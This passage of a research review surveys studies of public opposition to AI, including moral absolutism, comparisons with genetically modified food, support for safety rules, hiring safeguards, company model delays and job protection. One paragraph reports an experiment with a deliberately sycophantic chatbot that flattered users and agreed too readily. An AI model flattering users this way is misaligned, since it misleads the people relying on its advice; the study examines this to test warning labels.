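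"Most opponents" can mean any share above half. If most opponents of every use were absolute opponents, they would make up between 3% and 6% of the public for the least unpopular use and between 22% and 44% for the most unpopular. But this may not be true of every use. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits when they judged AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not chatbots, the fourth use. So there is no single figure for absolute opposition to AI, and someone may object absolutely to an AI companion while using a chatbot every day.

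Inzlicht calls moralisers a minority in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). An absolute objection can be reasonable. For example, most people would refuse to bring back slavery no matter how much it raised output. Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could also be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what we know about the technology.

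The researchers also looked for moral language in 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and it surged after the launches of the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The headlines are weaker evidence about the public than the surveys are. A headline about a chatbot that harmed a child uses moral language to report a consequence, and a reader shocked by it might stop objecting once the company fixed the fault.

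### One attitude behind many objections

People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others. If they had judged each use on its own risks and benefits, their views of AI art would have revealed little about their views of AI lawyers. The researchers used structural equation models, which estimate underlying attitudes from the pattern of people's answers, and a model with a single underlying attitude fitted best. The Clearer Thinking study found something similar for worries, as people who worried more about one aspect of AI tended to worry more about others.

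The early version took this result as support for the idea that a moral attitude to AI comes first and shapes people's later arguments about its effects. But a model of answers collected at one time can't show which came first, and a single factual belief about AI companies could produce the same pattern, as it could in the Clearer Thinking study. Even if a single attitude tends to make the same people the most hostile to each use, the range from 6% to 44% shows that the use also matters a great deal.

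The most relevant finding for concessions is that moralisers typically justified their opposition in practical terms. If someone objects that AI lawyers make mistakes but also says that no benefit would change their view, paying to make AI lawyers more accurate might not reduce their opposition.

A practical reason for opposing something can be sincere even if the opposition doesn't depend on it. An opponent of torture may sincerely object that it produces false confessions, yet still oppose it if the confessions were true. In this report's terms, false confessions are a stated reason but not a driver. Researchers could only confirm that the same is true of AI's mistakes by removing them, at least in a vignette, and checking whether opposition fell.

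### Moral attitudes and the use of AI

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* also measured behaviour, because people can exaggerate their principles in a survey. Participants returned 75 and 573 days after the earlier surveys for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in a person's earlier moralisation score was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use. If people with an average score used AI for 50 out of 100 pieces of work, people one standard deviation above them would use it for about 29.

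This is good evidence that the scores measure more than posturing, because after 19 months participants are unlikely to have avoided AI just to be consistent with their survey answers. But 29 out of 100 is well above zero, so the result shows only a difference in degree. People who moralise AI may also have had less practice with it, or may expect it to grade badly, in which case part of their reluctance was practical. And someone could refuse to use AI for life and still accept a law that let others use it.

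### What happens when AI is better and cheaper?

Simon Friis and James W. Riley of Harvard Business School seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025. They wanted to separate objections that would fade as AI improved from objections that would not. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 US adults each judged a sample from a list of 940 occupations. Participants first considered AI as it was, then imagined that it could outperform people at the job at a much lower cost.

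Friis and Riley found that a majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. But 12% of occupations stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant, including work in caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. The economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports that, on a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and file clerks 2.17. Friis and Riley concluded that most resistance to AI at work comes from doubts about its performance.

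These are percentages of occupations, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of people in the other surveys. An occupation counts toward the 58% once just over half of its raters support automating it. Up to 49% may still oppose it, and all of those opponents could do so however well AI performed. If 30% of the public opposed AI bookkeepers, most of them at any level of performance, bookkeeping would still count as an occupation that people are willing to automate. So better AI could win majorities for most occupations even if most of the remaining opponents would never change their minds.

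The 12% depends heavily on how Friis and Riley defined a repugnant occupation. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a seminar on moral limits to AI at work, describes their method. Participants rated statements such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Friis and Riley averaged the answers for each occupation and called it repugnant only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 4, the neutral midpoint. Each participant rated ten occupations, which gives 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the average, so an occupation would need an average of about 4.7 to qualify. One with an average of 4.4 would count as "morally ambivalent". A larger survey would have narrower intervals and would probably classify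 more than 12% of occupations as repugnant.

Even with better and cheaper AI, 42% of occupations lacked majority support. Only 12% counted as repugnant, so at least 30% lacked a majority for some other reason. Participants may have worried about the people who would lose their jobs, and cheaper AI makes that worry worse. Objections about jobs, profit or consent do not clearly fit under either performance or principle, and a change in policy might address them even though a better machine would not.

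Friis and Riley's participants also had to predict their own reactions, as in Graham and Coppock's counterfactual format. Opposition could well fall less than the survey implies, at least until people have seen the better AI at work.

Asking people about whole occupations may exaggerate how absolute their opposition to AI is. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they accepted it for some tasks but not others. One marketing worker, Bella, accepted AI for extending an existing promotional image but not for making a whole show poster, because that would be "taking away the integrity of art itself". One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write it. Either might have sounded like an absolute opponent if asked about "AI in marketing" or "AI in teaching". A rule that kept particular tasks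 for humans might satisfy both.

### No benefit is not the same as no concession

For *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues recruited 197 people through Prolific, a paid research site, and asked each of them whether five uses of AI should be developed. About half judged AI in jobs, such as lawyer, primary school teacher and telemarketer, and the rest judged personal health tools. Participants explained their decisions in their own words, then completed a sentence about what would reverse them. Someone who rejected an AI lawyer, for example, had to complete a statement along the lines of "Lawyer AI should be developed if...".

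The researchers used an AI model to sort the explanations. Some people weighed benefits against drawbacks, while others applied a rule, such as that certain work needs human empathy. People who rejected a use relied on rules more than people who accepted it and were also more concerned about effects on society. Participants were less willing to accept AI in the jobs than in the health tools, and they disagreed more about the jobs.

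The link between rejection and rules fits the moralisation study, but the sentence about reversing the decision assumes that something would change the person's mind. An absolute opponent would have to ignore the wording and write that nothing would. This probably makes people sound more flexible than they are, while offering them the answer "no matter how great the benefits" probably makes them sound less flexible than they are. The true share of absolute opponents is likely between the figures that the two methods would give. The sample is also small, with about 100 judgments of each use.

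Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 US adults to judge 12 uses of AI each, from a set of 100 that ranged from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. The journal version (Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses.

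That figure is high partly because it is based on the average rating of each use, which smooths out differences between people. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The five qualities therefore predict very well which uses the public will dislike, but are a much poorer guide to why a particular person dislikes one. The order of the questions also matters, because participants ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability. Someone who found the idea of a robot lover revolting may have ticked "unnatural", "risky" and "dishonest" to express that.

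Still, only two of the five qualities, risk and benefit, concern the consequences that absolute opponents say they disregard. The other three might call for different concessions. A law that made a named official answer for every decision an AI system takes would address reduced accountability, and a duty to disclose the use of AI would address dishonesty. It's hard to think of a concession that would make a use less unnatural, though it might become less so with time.

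Absolute opponents say that no benefit or reduction in risk would change their view, but other changes still might. For example, an illustrator might want AI art banned, however large its benefits, because companies trained the systems on artists' work without asking. The moralisation study would class her as an absolute opponent, yet she might accept a system whose makers had obtained every artist's permission. Surveys that cover only risks and benefits can't distinguish her from someone who would reject AI art however companies made it.

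Support for military AI can depend heavily on whether a human stays in control. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). In every country, support was lowest for AI that kills without human control, and it fell as the system took over more of the decision. People who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of fully autonomous killing, but this view had little connection with their support for military AI overall. Even this strong moral objection applied to a particular use, and keeping a human in charge would at least partly address it.

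### The same measure on genetically modified food

Psychologists tried to count absolute opponents of genetically modified food before anyone did so for AI, and Yoel Inbar worked on both projects. For *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed US residents who matched the population on gender, age and income. Of these, 64% opposed genetic modification, and 71% of the opponents agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Absolute opponents therefore made up 45% of the sample.

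The shares were even higher in a later study of 1,599 people in three countries. Respondents could say that they did not oppose genetically engineering plants and animals, or that it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The national figures come from a talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, and the French and German shares of opponents come from their article *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*.

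| Country | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed | Absolute share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 82% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93% |

The US figure in the last column is 53 divided by 65. These answers don't measure what shoppers buy, but if we take them literally, evidence about the safety or usefulness of GM food could win over at most a small minority of its opponents in each of the three countries.

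The two US surveys found almost the same overall opposition, at 64% and 65%, but absolute opponents made up 45% of the sample in one and 53% in the other. Some people may have hardened their views between the surveys. Differences in the samples or the questions could also have produced the gap, in which case the number of absolute opponents depends partly on how researchers count them.

### Do absolute opponents mean what they say?

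Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the US data and argued that the supposedly absolute opponents cared about harm. Among them, beliefs about risk and harm accounted for 30 times more of the variation in moral judgments than disgust did. If people ignored consequences, their beliefs about harm should not predict their judgments so well. Gray and Schein called this opposition "empty absolutism" because respondents were only describing how they would judge a hypothetical situation.

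In their rejoinder, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin replied that they had not claimed absolute opponents are unable to think about harm. A person can believe that GM food is dangerous and also believe that it would be wrong if it were safe. The correlation between perceived harm and opposition doesn't show that people object because of the harm, since moral disapproval may itself make a food seem more dangerous.

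A second dispute was about the emotion behind the answers. Scott and colleagues had found that absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, both in general and by the thought of eating GM food. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found the same association with a standard measure of disgust. But when they asked more precise questions, feeling "creeped out" by strange and subtly abnormal events, which is closer to fear, predicted absolute opposition. They suggested that ordinary people and psychologists mean different things by "disgust", and warned that their field could base policy advice on "a sheer miscommunication between a researcher and a subject". Inbar and Scott replied in 2018 that people respond to GM food with more disgust than fear. Royzman and colleagues answered that people mainly felt worry and suspicion, and that hardly anyone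 felt disgust.

Whether opposition comes from fear or disgust matters for concessions because people usually fear a particular outcome. People who worry that GM food has hidden effects might accept it after decades without any, but a record of safety would do less to persuade someone who finds the food revolting. Royzman and his co-authors also argued that many "absolute" answers rest on beliefs about consequences. Someone who agrees that GM food should be illegal "no matter how minor the risks" may simply not believe that the risks could be minor. Similarly, readers of Haidt's story about the siblings may not believe that the siblings came to no harm.

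The best evidence that moral objections aren't just worries about safety comes from attempts to change people's minds. Inbar and colleagues reported in their 2019 talk that opposition fell specifically in response to messages that answered the moral objection. If people were really worried about safety, messages about safety should have worked at least as well. However, "absolute" is too strong a word for much of this opposition, since the right argument could reduce it. The question probably identifies people whom reassurance about safety is unlikely to persuade, but it doesn't show that nothing would persuade them.

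### What this means for the AI figures

The AI surveys have the same problems. A question about whether benefits would change someone's view is a kind of change question, so it is open to response substitution. Respondents may also doubt that AI could ever be as beneficial as they are asked to suppose. Both problems inflate the number of absolute opponents. Suppose that 44% of people oppose a use and 60% of those opponents give an absolute answer, which makes 26% of the public. If a third of that group would accept the use once they believed it was safe and helpful, the true share of absolute opponents would be about 18% of the public.

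The grading task shows that moral attitudes to AI affect what people do, so the answers shouldn't be dismissed as empty either. But the task measured how strongly people moralised AI, not how many would reject every offer. The published shares are best treated as upper limits on the share of people whom no benefit would persuade. So is the share of residents who say they would refuse any payment for a data centre.

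Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that could give a better estimate. They planned to ask about 1,500 US adults to choose between human decisions and an AI system, either for weapons or for judging court cases. The AI starts out 1% better than the human system, and the improvement rises in steps to 30%, then up to 100% for people who still refuse. A "never-switcher" rejects the AI at every step. Because the experiment offers specific improvements instead of a vague promise of great benefits, a refusal is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the question.

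Participants also decide what happens to a $100 donation to an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field. Leaving it unchanged earns them a bonus of $0.75, halving it or raising it by half earns them $0.50, and cancelling or doubling it earns them nothing. The bonuses are tiny, but an opponent who doubles the donation gives up money to oppose AI, which a survey answer doesn't require.

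The most useful part of the design is the random assignment of participants to read about either an AI that acts alone or one that a human can overrule. If human oversight sharply reduced the number of never-switchers, many people whom better performance alone could not win over would turn out to require human control before accepting AI.

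## Do safety rules win over people who cite risk?

Someone can want strict safety standards for AI for the same reason they oppose it, and still oppose it after a legislature passes them. So risk may not be the easiest objection to meet, even though governments have long experience writing safety rules and large majorities say they want them for AI.

### Which rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in each field. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either governments or technology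 firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

People chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preferences for governments over technology firms as regulators and for international over national rules were smaller, at 2.9 points each. The preference for safety was similar in all three fields, at about 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. The other two preferences varied more. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms as regulators of workplace AI, and their preference for international rules was strongest in warfare.

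In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the choice. A 12.5-point gap therefore implies that when the purposes differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The ratings suggest a milder preference, since a safety purpose added 0.22 points on the seven-point scale and even the less popular kinds of proposal averaged above the neutral midpoint. Most respondents wanted AI regulated and would have accepted either purpose.

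The table gives the gaps by country in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
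| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

A promise to put safety first might therefore appeal much more to people in Britain than in India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may give more weight to economic growth. Safety's lead was also 8.5 points smaller among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Most of the officials and executives who decide what to offer belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

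The US result agrees with an ordinary poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half thought the same about promoting innovation.

### Do people who see AI as risky want safety more?

The seven-country study also comes closest to testing whether people who cite risk respond more to safety rules. Before the conjoint, respondents placed AI on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). Lundgren and Tallberg found that safety's lead over innovation was substantially larger among people who answered 5–7 than among those who answered 1–3. It was also larger among people who found AI's consequences unpredictable and those who expected AI to affect them badly. The researchers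 had registered all three predictions in advance. They chart the differences but don't report their size, so we can't say how many points a worry about risk adds.

Seeing AI as risky had much less effect on whether people preferred governments to firms or international to national rules. This suggests that people who see AI as risky respond more to the feature that matches their concern and don't simply favour whatever sounds more restrictive. That gives some support to the idea that people's reasons predict which concessions reduce their opposition.

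However, the scale comes close to measuring overall attitude toward AI, which is broader than a stated reason. A translator who opposes AI because it is destroying her profession could reasonably call it "always a risk" to society, even if she has no interest in safety testing. The result may therefore mean only that people who dislike AI prefer safety rules to innovation rules.

The study also can't separate the appeal of safety from a dislike of AI innovation, because every proposal had one purpose or the other. An opponent of AI has a reason to reject a proposal meant to strengthen AI innovation, and would pick the alternative even if they thought safety rules were useless. Proposals with no stated purpose would have helped.

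The most important limit is that respondents judged rules rather than AI itself, so the study shows which rules people prefer but not whether any rule makes opponents of AI less opposed. Support for regulation is a poor proxy for opposition to AI. Across the seven countries, the correlation between seeing AI as risky and agreeing that AI needs regulation was only 0.11. Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI and also the most supportive of regulating it, with an average of 5.59 out of 7. Many people seem to want rules for a technology they like, as they do for cars and medicines.

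The study also found that respondents who saw AI as riskier had less confidence in technology companies (a correlation of −0.37) and in their national government (−0.26). They may therefore be less likely to believe that a safety law would work, since it needs a government to enforce it and companies to obey it. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of US adults had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or none.

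### What people say rules would do for them

Polls suggest that rules would reassure many people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. According to UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against an AI's decision, and 61% of more information about how AI had contributed to a decision.

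These questions ask people how a law would change their comfort with AI, so some may have answered "more comfortable" simply to show that they want a law. The rise from 62% to 72% could mean that more people would find a law reassuring, or that more people had become worried and wanted something done. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* uses the 72% to argue that the public wants regulation while governments are retreating from it. The figure supports that argument well, but it is much weaker evidence that 72% of people would feel better once a law existed.

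The counterfactual format would be a better guide, and a randomised experiment would be better still. Such experiments exist for particular products and safeguards.

### What safeguards do in experiments

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Participants made eight choices between pairs of systems that might judge their own job applications. The table shows how much more often they chose a system when it had each improvement.

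| Improvement to the hiring system | Increase in choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human will reconsider a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
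| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

In both the polls and the experiment, people liked a right of appeal slightly more than an explanation. The audit had the smallest effect in the experiment, although independent checks are among the most popular policies in polls. Poll respondents judge each policy alone, so their answers don't show that they would give up an audit to keep a human in charge. The comparison is also loose because bias audits differ from the safety standards that pollsters usually ask about.

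The experiment also tested why people want safeguards. The value applicants placed on an appeal changed by less than three points as the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected varied from 10% to 30%, and the value of asking for a human from the start was just as steady. If applicants valued an appeal because it corrects mistakes, it should have been worth more when the system made more errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value these rights partly for their own sake, perhaps because a right to be heard shows respect. They acknowledge that applicants might also have doubted appeals would work in a system that made so many errors.

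If their interpretation is right, accuracy and a right of appeal address different objections, even though an applicant might describe both as "AI makes mistakes". A company that halved its error rate would address the first objection but not the second, which is more about consent than risk.

However, participants had to choose one system from each pair. They also rated how acceptable each system was, and the improvements ranked in a similar order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the forced choice. But the sample consisted of job seekers, not opponents of AI, and the published effects are averages across all of them. Using a system also doesn't imply accepting it. On five-point scales, participants averaged 3.24 for intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring and 2.85 for belief that the practice is legitimate. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and still intended to apply.

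Certificates have worked less well than human involvement. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing part of an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no guarantee. A second read that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser as unbiased, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser. Participants decided how much money to hand over and reported how much they trusted the adviser.

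The guarantees had almost no effect on trust. The median participant invested more with the mathematically verified adviser, but the researchers describe this only as a difference in their sample. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed then changed participants' trust substantially. If the same is true of AI in general, a safety certificate would do little to increase trust until people had seen the certified systems behave well for some time.

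People still say that certificates matter. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. They also cite a 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which people rated a seal for mathematical verification as more important than seals for transparency or training data, but certification labels had no effect on trust. These results come from different samples, so the contrast isn't exact, but we would expect a contrast like this if people are better at saying what ought to reassure them than at predicting what will.

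Wischnewski and colleagues explained their result by proposing a tipping point, above which people already trust a system enough that a label adds nothing. If so, labels could still work on people who distrust AI. Researchers would have to recruit opponents of AI to find out, but the robo-adviser study recruited from a general panel.

Some safety measures make people trust AI less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Participants saw either no label or one of three warnings. A label that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about its sycophancy or the effects of sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in its morals, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and people said they were less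 likely to use it again. The warnings did little to stop the chatbot's advice from influencing people.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a smaller study, tested reminders of the risks on people using AI chatbots. Users became more careful about individual answers, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. A rule that requires warnings may protect people a little without making them like AI any better, and it could confirm the fears of someone who already thinks AI is dangerous. Lower trust can be a good result if the system doesn't deserve trust, but it doesn't mean that opposition has fallen. A warning is also a weaker concession than a repair, because it leaves the flaw in place.

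These experiments show that safeguards can make a particular system more acceptable, and that human control and better performance have much larger effects than audits or certificates. None of the experiments measured opposition to AI as a whole or compared people who had cited risk with people who had given other reasons.

### Did the companies' own safety steps change opinion?

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies took the kind of step that people worried about risk had been asking for. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes OpenAI's decision to hold back a model planned for October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably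 its models do what people intend.

The public had seemed receptive. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a poll, taken before either step, in which nearly three in four Americans said technology firms weren't doing enough to prevent harm and more than half said slowing AI development would be good.

No published poll has measured the effect of either step. The only before-and-after figures from around the time of OpenAI's decision come from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. In a survey on 1–5 October, just after the news about OpenAI, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, a net improvement of 10 points.

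Crediting OpenAI for the improvement would be a mistake. The balance improved by 16 points among Republicans and by 22 points among men aged 55 and over, which returned both groups to about where they had been in December 2025. President Trump had recently argued at a summit with technology companies that they should regulate themselves, and Republicans may have been following him. His message was close to the opposite of a safety rule. News coverage and ordinary variation between samples could also have contributed. Navigator Research doesn't report the change separately for people who worry about risk, which is the comparison that would help.

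Many people may not have heard of the companies' steps. In the October survey, 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei. Yet according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. The surveys covered different age groups, but it is unlikely that most young people had formed an opinion of someone so few adults knew of. Many were probably expressing distrust of AI companies in general, which a single decision by one company would do little to change.

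Distrust also affects how people who hear the news interpret it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, writes that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. When a company shelves a model over safety tests, a sceptic may see the delay as publicity, or as proof that the technology is as dangerous as they feared, since the company is admitting that it built a model that failed the tests.

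In the seven-country conjoint, by contrast, a safety purpose raised support nearly as much when technology firms wrote the rules as when governments did, and the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance. But respondents could take for granted that the firms' rules would strengthen safety, which few people would assume of a real company's promise.

Because so few people know about the two decisions, a pollster could still test whether people's stated reasons for opposing AI predict how they respond to a concession such as Anthropic's delay. Telling some respondents that a government had ordered the delay would show whether people who cite risk object to the pace of development or to the companies that set it.

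## Do job protection, shared profits or consent reduce opposition?

A company could follow every safety rule and still put people out of work, keep all the profits and train its systems on artists' drawings without asking. People who object to AI on those grounds would need a different concession, such as a guaranteed job, a share of the gains or a right to refuse. There are far more polls than experiments on these offers. Most of the experiments measure related attitudes, such as whether people think a firm acted fairly or which policies they want, rather than opposition itself.

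### A politician promises to protect workers

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment conducted in autumn 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Most read one of three short statements by an invented politician, and the rest read nothing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave arguments for their answer, and chose whether to sign one of three Change.org petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

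| Statement | Forecast | Promise | Wanted politicians to intervene | Cited job losses | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | New jobs and higher productivity | Promote AI | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | Uncertain | Promote AI and protect workers | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | Fewer jobs and lower wages | Protect workers | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8* |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to cite job losses and to want government action, even though it included a promise to protect workers. The promise may still have lowered concern, but by less than the accompanying grim forecast raised it. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed another group that read the same forecast without the promise.

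Demand for government action is also a poor proxy for opposition to AI. The petitions are a better measure of whether a promise satisfies people. One asked politicians to protect workers, so people who had just read a promise of protection might see less need to sign it. In the US, the share willing to sign that petition fell by 4.4 points among people who read the balanced statement, which contained the promise. But it fell by 5.2 points among people who read the optimistic statement, which offered workers no protection, so the promise probably wasn't the cause. Neither statement had a detectable effect on that petition in Germany or Italy. Agreeing to sign a petition is also a weak sign of commitment. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, but only about 3% went to the website and signed.

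After reading three paragraphs by a fictional politician, respondents were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses among their reasons. A pollster who asked about AI just after a real speech of this kind might find many more people who seemed to want job protection. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, demand for intervention no longer differed by which statement they had read.

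Before showing people any statements, the researchers asked an open question about how automation and AI were affecting jobs. About 37% of the answers were pessimistic and 11% optimistic. Comparing people who had already raised the jobs objection with people who hadn't is roughly like testing whether a concession works better on people whose objection it addresses. The pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among the optimists, perhaps because the pessimists were already very concerned. The optimistic statement lowered concern about job losses, and demand for intervention, only among the pessimists, but it forecast new jobs and didn't offer a concession.

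### What makes job losses seem fair?

An older experiment varied what happened to the workers. In March 2022, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues asked roughly 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US about a manufacturer that introduces new labour-saving technology (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). A sixth of them read a news-style account that mentioned only the downsides, with up to 150 people losing their jobs and the rest taking lower wages. Another sixth read that the firm would gain some jobs and lose others, and that its prices could fall. The remaining two-thirds judged four conjoint tables with exact figures for jobs, wages and prices.

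Everyone rated how far they agreed that the firm's decision was fair, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 for the costs alone, 3.68 for the vague account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 for the tables. On average, the tables showed a net loss of 33 jobs out of 400 and a 25% pay cut for the low-skilled workers who remained. Magistro and colleagues suggest that people who read the vague account imagined something better. Similarly, respondents to a poll question about "support for displaced workers" could each imagine a generous scheme, and a real one with a budget and eligibility rules might be less popular.

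Within the tables, people thought the decision fairer when the firm cut fewer jobs or created more of them. They also reacted to pay cuts but not to pay rises. In the best combination analysed, the firm halved its price, hired 150 high-skilled workers and dismissed 50 of its 200 low-skilled ones. In the worst, it kept its price the same, hired nobody and dismissed 150. The average fairness ratings were 3.60 and 3.09, a gap of only about half a point despite the very different outcomes for workers. Even in the best combination, the firm dismissed a quarter of its low-skilled staff, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a job guarantee.

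Support for retraining, a basic income, a tax on automation and five other policies was about the same in all three groups, including the one that read only about dismissals and pay cuts. Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, found something similar when they gave people different forecasts for the arrival of "transformative AI", from 2026 to 2060. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for government responses such as retraining. If news of job losses doesn't raise demand for retraining, that demand is probably a poor measure of how much people fear losing jobs to AI.

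### Jobs against other objections

*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) compared the jobs objection with others in a single conjoint experiment, run in 2019. Each of the 932 participants, from five countries, saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven features, including the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent. The table shows how many percentage points some of these features changed the probability that people would prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk again marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

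| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment (somewhat high in India) | 15 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Collects private data without consent | 22 | 14 | −3* | 9* | 8 |
| Discriminates | 17 | 10 | 9 | 4* | 2* |

In every country, creating jobs offset most or all of the effect of the unemployment risk, even though the risk fell on people like the respondent and the new jobs went to society at large. This suggests that a credible plan to create jobs could address much of the objection about jobs, even among people who would not get the new ones.

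Job protection would not answer the other objections. Ehret used the estimates to predict how people would treat an algorithm that took data without consent, discriminated, was impossible to understand, and made choices between humans and money. Even if it created jobs and threatened none, people in all five countries would be at least as likely to prohibit it as the average algorithm, and people in Germany would be more likely to.

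The samples were small, averaging about 186 people per country, so the differences between countries are uncertain. Respondents had to choose between algorithms, but they also rated their approval of each one, and the ratings gave similar results.

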